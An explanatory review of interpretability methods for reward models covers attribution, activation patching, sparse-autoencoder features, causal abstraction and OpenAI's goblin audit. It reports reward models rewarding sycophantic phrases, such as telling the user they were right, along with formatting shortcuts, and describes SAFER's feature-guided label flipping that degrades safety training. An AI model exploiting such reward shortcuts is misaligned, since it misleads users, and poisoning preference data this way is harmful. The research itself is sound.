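A reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the final hidden state is the token's starting state plus 64 outputs. Multiplying this sum by the reward direction w splits the score in the same way:

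score = w · starting state + Σ (w · attention output + w · MLP output) + constant

Each term is one part's contribution to the score. Subtracting response B's contributions from response A's shows which parts account for the gap between their scores. The split is only approximate because, before applying the reward direction, the network rescales the final hidden state by an amount that differs between responses.

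Nadaf built the *reward-lens* library around this formula and applied it to a Skywork reward model and ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. In one measurement, Nadaf applied the reward direction to the hidden state after every layer and recorded where the score gap between the two responses first reached half its final size. In Skywork, this happened about 90% of the way through the network for all four kinds of pair (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity). In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 64% to 78%, with much more variation between pairs.

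The measurement detects information only once it points along the reward direction, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that Skywork decides late. A network could detect a wrong dose in layer 10, store that information in some other direction, and turn it into a lower score in layer 29. ArmoRM's figures are even harder to interpret because its gate weights the 19 heads differently for each prompt. The library uses the plain average of the heads' directions, which may not match the direction that produces the score for a given prompt.

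In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every quality Nadaf reports. Skywork's ten largest contributors were nearly the same for all four kinds of pair, while ArmoRM's differed more. But a single layer does many things, so Skywork could still use quite different features to score safety and helpfulness.

### Copying activity from one response to another

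Activation patching tests what happens to the score when part of the network's activity changes. The researcher runs the reward model on both responses and saves the activity. The model then processes the preferred response again, but with one part's activity copied from the rejected response. If A is preferred to B, the result is:

patching effect = (A's original score − A's score after copying) ÷ (A's original score − B's score)

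Suppose A scores 2.3, B scores 1.2, and copying one part's activity from B into A lowers A's score to 1.75. The drop of 0.55 is half the original gap of 1.1, so the effect is 0.5. Copying from A into B instead tests whether that part's activity is enough to raise B's score.

A part's contribution includes only what it adds directly to the score, while its patching effect also includes what later layers do with its output. An early layer might add nothing along the reward direction but supply information that all the later layers depend on. The two measures may therefore rank the parts differently.

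Nadaf compared the rankings for all 64 parts and found average rank correlations of −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last MLP made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but had almost no patching effect. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31 points. Nadaf concludes that contributions are useful for exploration but can't replace interventions.

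The advice is sensible, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. Each average comes from only three pairs, one each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and the six individual correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125. The paper also has a single author, so an independent repeat would be valuable. It need not take much computing time, since patching all 64 parts for one pair takes about half an hour on one graphics processor.

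A bigger problem is that the library copies a part's activity at every position in the text. The first layer comes straight after the input, so replacing its output everywhere is close to swapping one text for the other. A large change in the score is then unsurprising and is weak evidence of how the network judges either text.

The 30-point change is also much larger than the 6.4-point average gap between helpfulness responses. One likely reason is that the original tokens' starting states remain in place, so the network processes a mixture of two unrelated texts. The library can check for such unnatural activity, but Nadaf reports no results from that check.

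The last MLP's tiny effect is suspicious for a different reason. Replacing its output at the final token should change the score by roughly the difference in its contributions to the two responses. Nadaf suggests that a late MLP matters little because parallel paths in the network compensate for changes to it, but no layer comes after the last one, so nothing can compensate.

The negative correlations may come partly from how the patching method handles texts of different lengths. The library copies activity only up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its original activity. After the last layer, the score depends only on that token, so the measured effect would be zero however much the MLP contributed. Pairs of equal length that differ in one word would avoid this problem and most of the mixing of texts.

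### Adding a concept to the hidden state

Nadaf also calculated a vector for each of six concepts by averaging the difference in hidden states between examples with more and less of the concept. The vector's alignment is its similarity to the reward direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Nadaf then added different amounts of the vector to the hidden state and measured how quickly the score rose, a rate the paper calls the causal slope. These are the results for Skywork, with the ratio of the two measures in the last column:

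| Concept | Alignment | Causal slope | Slope ÷ alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The ratio is almost constant because the library, by default, takes the vector from the final layer and adds it back there, just before the reward direction turns the hidden state into a score. Apart from the final rescaling, adding an amount α of a vector v with length 1 changes the score by

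w · (h + αv) − w · h = α × (length of w) × alignment

The slope is therefore the alignment multiplied by a constant and adds no information beyond it. Nadaf treats the straight-line response as a strong sign that the network represents agreement as a direction, but adding small amounts of a random vector would also produce a nearly straight line.

The alignment also reveals little that a behavioural test would not. Applying the reward direction to the difference between two final hidden states gives the difference between their scores, apart from rescaling. A positive alignment therefore mostly means that Skywork gave higher scores to the examples with more of the concept. Adding the vector in an earlier layer would be more informative, because the remaining layers would have to process it before it could affect the score.

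### What features in a preference model respond to

Sparse autoencoders, which turn a hidden state into a short list of active features, allow more specific interventions than patching a whole layer. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used them on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on GPT-J, an older language model, and trained on Anthropic's preference data. They trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features each. They used an approximation that takes little compute to pick the 300 features that seemed to affect the score most, then checked these by removing them one at a time.

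Some of the features looked like crude shortcuts. Removing one that responded to the phrase "I don't know" raised the score of a preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features responded to pieces of web addresses, such as the characters after "https". The reward model scored responses containing made-up links below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

The researchers also wrote responses by hand to raise the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Saying that the user was right and the assistant was wrong raised the score even more, including on questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets. No sensible annotator would think such phrases improve an answer, so the reward model clearly differs from people here, at least on very short and artificial responses.

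The features explained only part of these effects. Removing four features related to thanks returned the score to the plain answer's level for one wording, but not for another. Removing the five strongest features for web addresses left some of the penalty. Features for famous names and film titles seemed important at first, but Riggs and Brinkmann could not use them to write higher-scoring responses.

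A commenter on the post traced the reward model's penalty on links to the training data. Among pairs where only one response contained "https://", annotators preferred the response with the link 199 times and the other response 940 times. Annotators may have rejected many of these responses because the links were fake or irrelevant. If so, the reward model learned to penalize links in general rather than fake or irrelevant ones.

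The same commenter warned that the handmade examples might show only how the model behaves on unusual text, and that it could judge ordinary responses in a more sophisticated way. Riggs and Brinkmann also examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, where crude features may be unusually common. Their reward model was weak even for its time, and Riggs expected a model behind ChatGPT to have fewer such problems. Another commenter asked whether reading high-scoring responses would have revealed the same shortcuts. Riggs and Brinkmann didn't test this, although removing a feature can isolate its effect more precisely than rewriting a response.

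### Safety features and formatting features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features that help reward models distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and fitted autoencoders to the models' activity. They ranked features by how much their activation differed between preferred and rejected responses, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety.

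One feature in the reward model responds to refusals and to text discouraging violence, hate speech and misinformation. Multiplying its activity by five raised the scores of preferred responses by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs, compared with 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. In one safety pair, the preferred response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected response's score did not change.

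The feature clearly affects the score but, like SARM's safety feature, it might detect only the usual wording of a refusal. Safe requests that sound dangerous would help to test this. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the request is for advice on backstabbing in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the label favours the helpful answer over a refusal. A reward model that used the feature the way people use a judgement about harm should not raise the refusal's score for this request.

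Shi and colleagues also used the 32 features to select training pairs and reversed their labels. They then trained new reward models on the altered data. This table shows RewardBench scores for the 3-billion-parameter model after reversing 5% of the labels:

| How the researchers selected pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| At random | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| By the reward model's score gap | 81.08 | 54.47 |
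| By the safety features | 75.14 | 90.50 |

Reversing labels lowered the safety score most when the features were used to select the pairs, and it left the chat score intact. Removing the 4% of pairs that the features ranked lowest, instead of reversing labels, raised the safety score to 96.46. The features are evidently good at identifying which pairs teach a model about safety. But a feature could sort training data well without affecting the original model's score, so the small multiplication experiment is more direct evidence about that model's decision process.

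*SteerRM* intervened on six existing reward models, including one from Skywork. The researchers found ten features that responded to formatting by using 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and the other in plain text. Switching these features off raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response. This suggests that the features had been leading the models to choose that response.

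Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, which the researchers take as evidence that the models process formatting early. But they searched only layers 0 to 9, because their autoencoders came from the original Llama model and reproduced the reward models' activity poorly in later layers. Formatting may also affect those later layers in ways the search could not find.

The intervention also replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which alone changed scores by about 0.65 to 1.14 points at the layers used. Its results therefore need to be compared with those from a reconstruction that leaves every feature on.

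### A direct test of the causal steps

These interventions test what a reward model relies on, but they don't compare the result with a prediction about people. Causal abstraction could provide that comparison. Atticus Geiger and co-authors introduced the method for neural networks in 2021, according to *CAuSE* (2025). Researchers using it describe a decision as a simple causal model with a few named variables, look for those variables in the network's activity, and test whether changing them has the same effect in the network as in the causal model.

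To test a reward model against people, researchers would first fit the causal model to human choices. Suppose annotators' choices fit this rule, where each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false:

value = −2 × contains a factual error + 0.5 × is long

Response A is short and correct, so its value is 0. Response B is long and contains an error, so its value is −1.5. The rule predicts that people choose A. Suppose the reward model also chooses A.

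The researchers then look for activity in a middle layer that represents whether a response contains an error. They run the reward model on a third response that contains an error and copy only that part of the activity into the model's processing of A. In the causal model, the same swap lowers A's value to −2, below B's −1.5, so the choice should change to B. If the reward model's score for A also falls below its score for B, the two models agree.

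*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding such variables, describes this swap as an interchange intervention. The result over many swaps is:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where both give the same output ÷ all swaps

Here are four possible swaps, with invented choices for the reward model:

| Copied activity | A's value | B's value | Human model picks | Reward model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
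| "Error" into A | −2.0 | −1.5 | B | B |
| "No error" into B | 0 | 0.5 | B | A |
| "Long" into A | 0.5 | −1.5 | A | A |
| "Short" into B | 0 | −2.0 | A | A |

The reward model agrees with the human model in three of the four cases, or 75%. But a reward model that always chose A, regardless of the swap, would still score 50%. The researchers should therefore report separately how often the reward model agrees with the human model when the latter predicts a change.

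Comparing reward models with people would also require a human ceiling, which is how closely people's judgments agree with each other. One way to estimate it is to fit a separate causal model to each annotator's choices and measure how often two annotators' models predict the same result for the same swaps.

Even perfect accuracy might not identify the rule that combines the variables, and weights recovered from choices have the same problem. A stricter rule that uses length only when errors don't settle the choice makes the same predictions as the weighted sum for all four swaps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the related criticism that the measure uses only the causal model's output, not its variables or how they interact.

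Measuring length in words would help distinguish the two rules. If every extra hundred words added 0.5 to the value, 500 extra words would make up for an error under the weighted sum, but no number of extra words would under the stricter rule. Researchers could then test which rule predicts people's choices and which predicts the reward model's choices after swaps.

Researchers need to run interventions on people as well as reward models, because a rule that fits people's choices may not describe how they make them. Researchers could ask annotators to choose between responses containing an error that most people miss, then tell some annotators about the error. If beliefs about accuracy affect choices as the causal model says, the annotators who were told should switch when the causal model predicts they will. This would change a belief without deceiving anyone.

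No published study appears to have run this test on a reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) comes fairly close. The study changed the final answer in maths solutions from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, and counted how often the reward model's score moved in the expected direction, using 100 pairs from each dataset for each kind of change. Because the study edited the text, it shows that the score responds to the answer but not which internal steps connect them. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses the term "causal abstraction" for part of a training method, not for a test of a model's internal activity.

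### When a mapping can fit any network

To swap a variable, researchers need a mapping that separates it from everything else in the hidden state. They usually look for a linear mapping, such as a rotation that puts "contains an error" on its own axis. After changing the value on that axis, they rotate the hidden state back and run the rest of the network.

The test becomes meaningless if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Even an untrained network usually produces different activity for different texts, so the activity contains enough information to work out the answer. A flexible mapping can then do the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

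They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The untrained models could not do the task, but a flexible mapping still gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. During training, simpler mappings became enough.

The same thing could happen with a reward model that does not use factual accuracy in its scoring. Its hidden state may still contain enough of the text for a powerful mapping to detect factual errors, and the mapping could then change the score as the human model predicts. The result would mistakenly look like evidence of a human-like process.

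The proof does not apply if researchers allow only linear mappings, but Sutter and colleagues argue that this restriction assumes networks store the relevant information linearly. They cite evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, although researchers had found one in small networks. Both claims can be true, because a network can contain information that has no known causal role.

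A linear mapping is therefore a reasonable starting point for reward models, but failing to find the variable with one wouldn't prove that it is absent. Researchers should also repeat the test on a reward model with random weights. If the same kind of mapping does nearly as well there, high accuracy on the trained model is weak evidence of what that model learned. Testing the mapping on new responses would help but would not be enough on its own, because a mapping that can detect errors itself may work just as well on those.

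### Reward models that outsiders cannot inspect

All these methods require the weights, so outside researchers can't use them on the reward models that leading laboratories keep private. Nadaf lists this as a basic limit of the library. Most of the open models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and it's unclear whether larger private ones use similar features or learn the same shortcuts.

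Laboratories can inspect their own reward models but publish little about what they find. One exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality later accounted for 66.7% of the mentions but only 2.5% of all responses.

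For the same tasks, OpenAI compared responses with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The company removed that reward and filtered the training data.

This was an audit of scores. The published account includes no measurements of the reward's internal workings and doesn't specify whether the reward came from a model that outputs a single score or from an LLM judge. The responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. Replacing only the creature words and scoring the responses again would show how much the words themselves affected the scores.

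A more human-like reward model might not have prevented the problem. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so an annotator judging one response might well have liked it too. The habit became annoying because it recurred across many conversations, which neither a person nor a reward model can detect from a single response.
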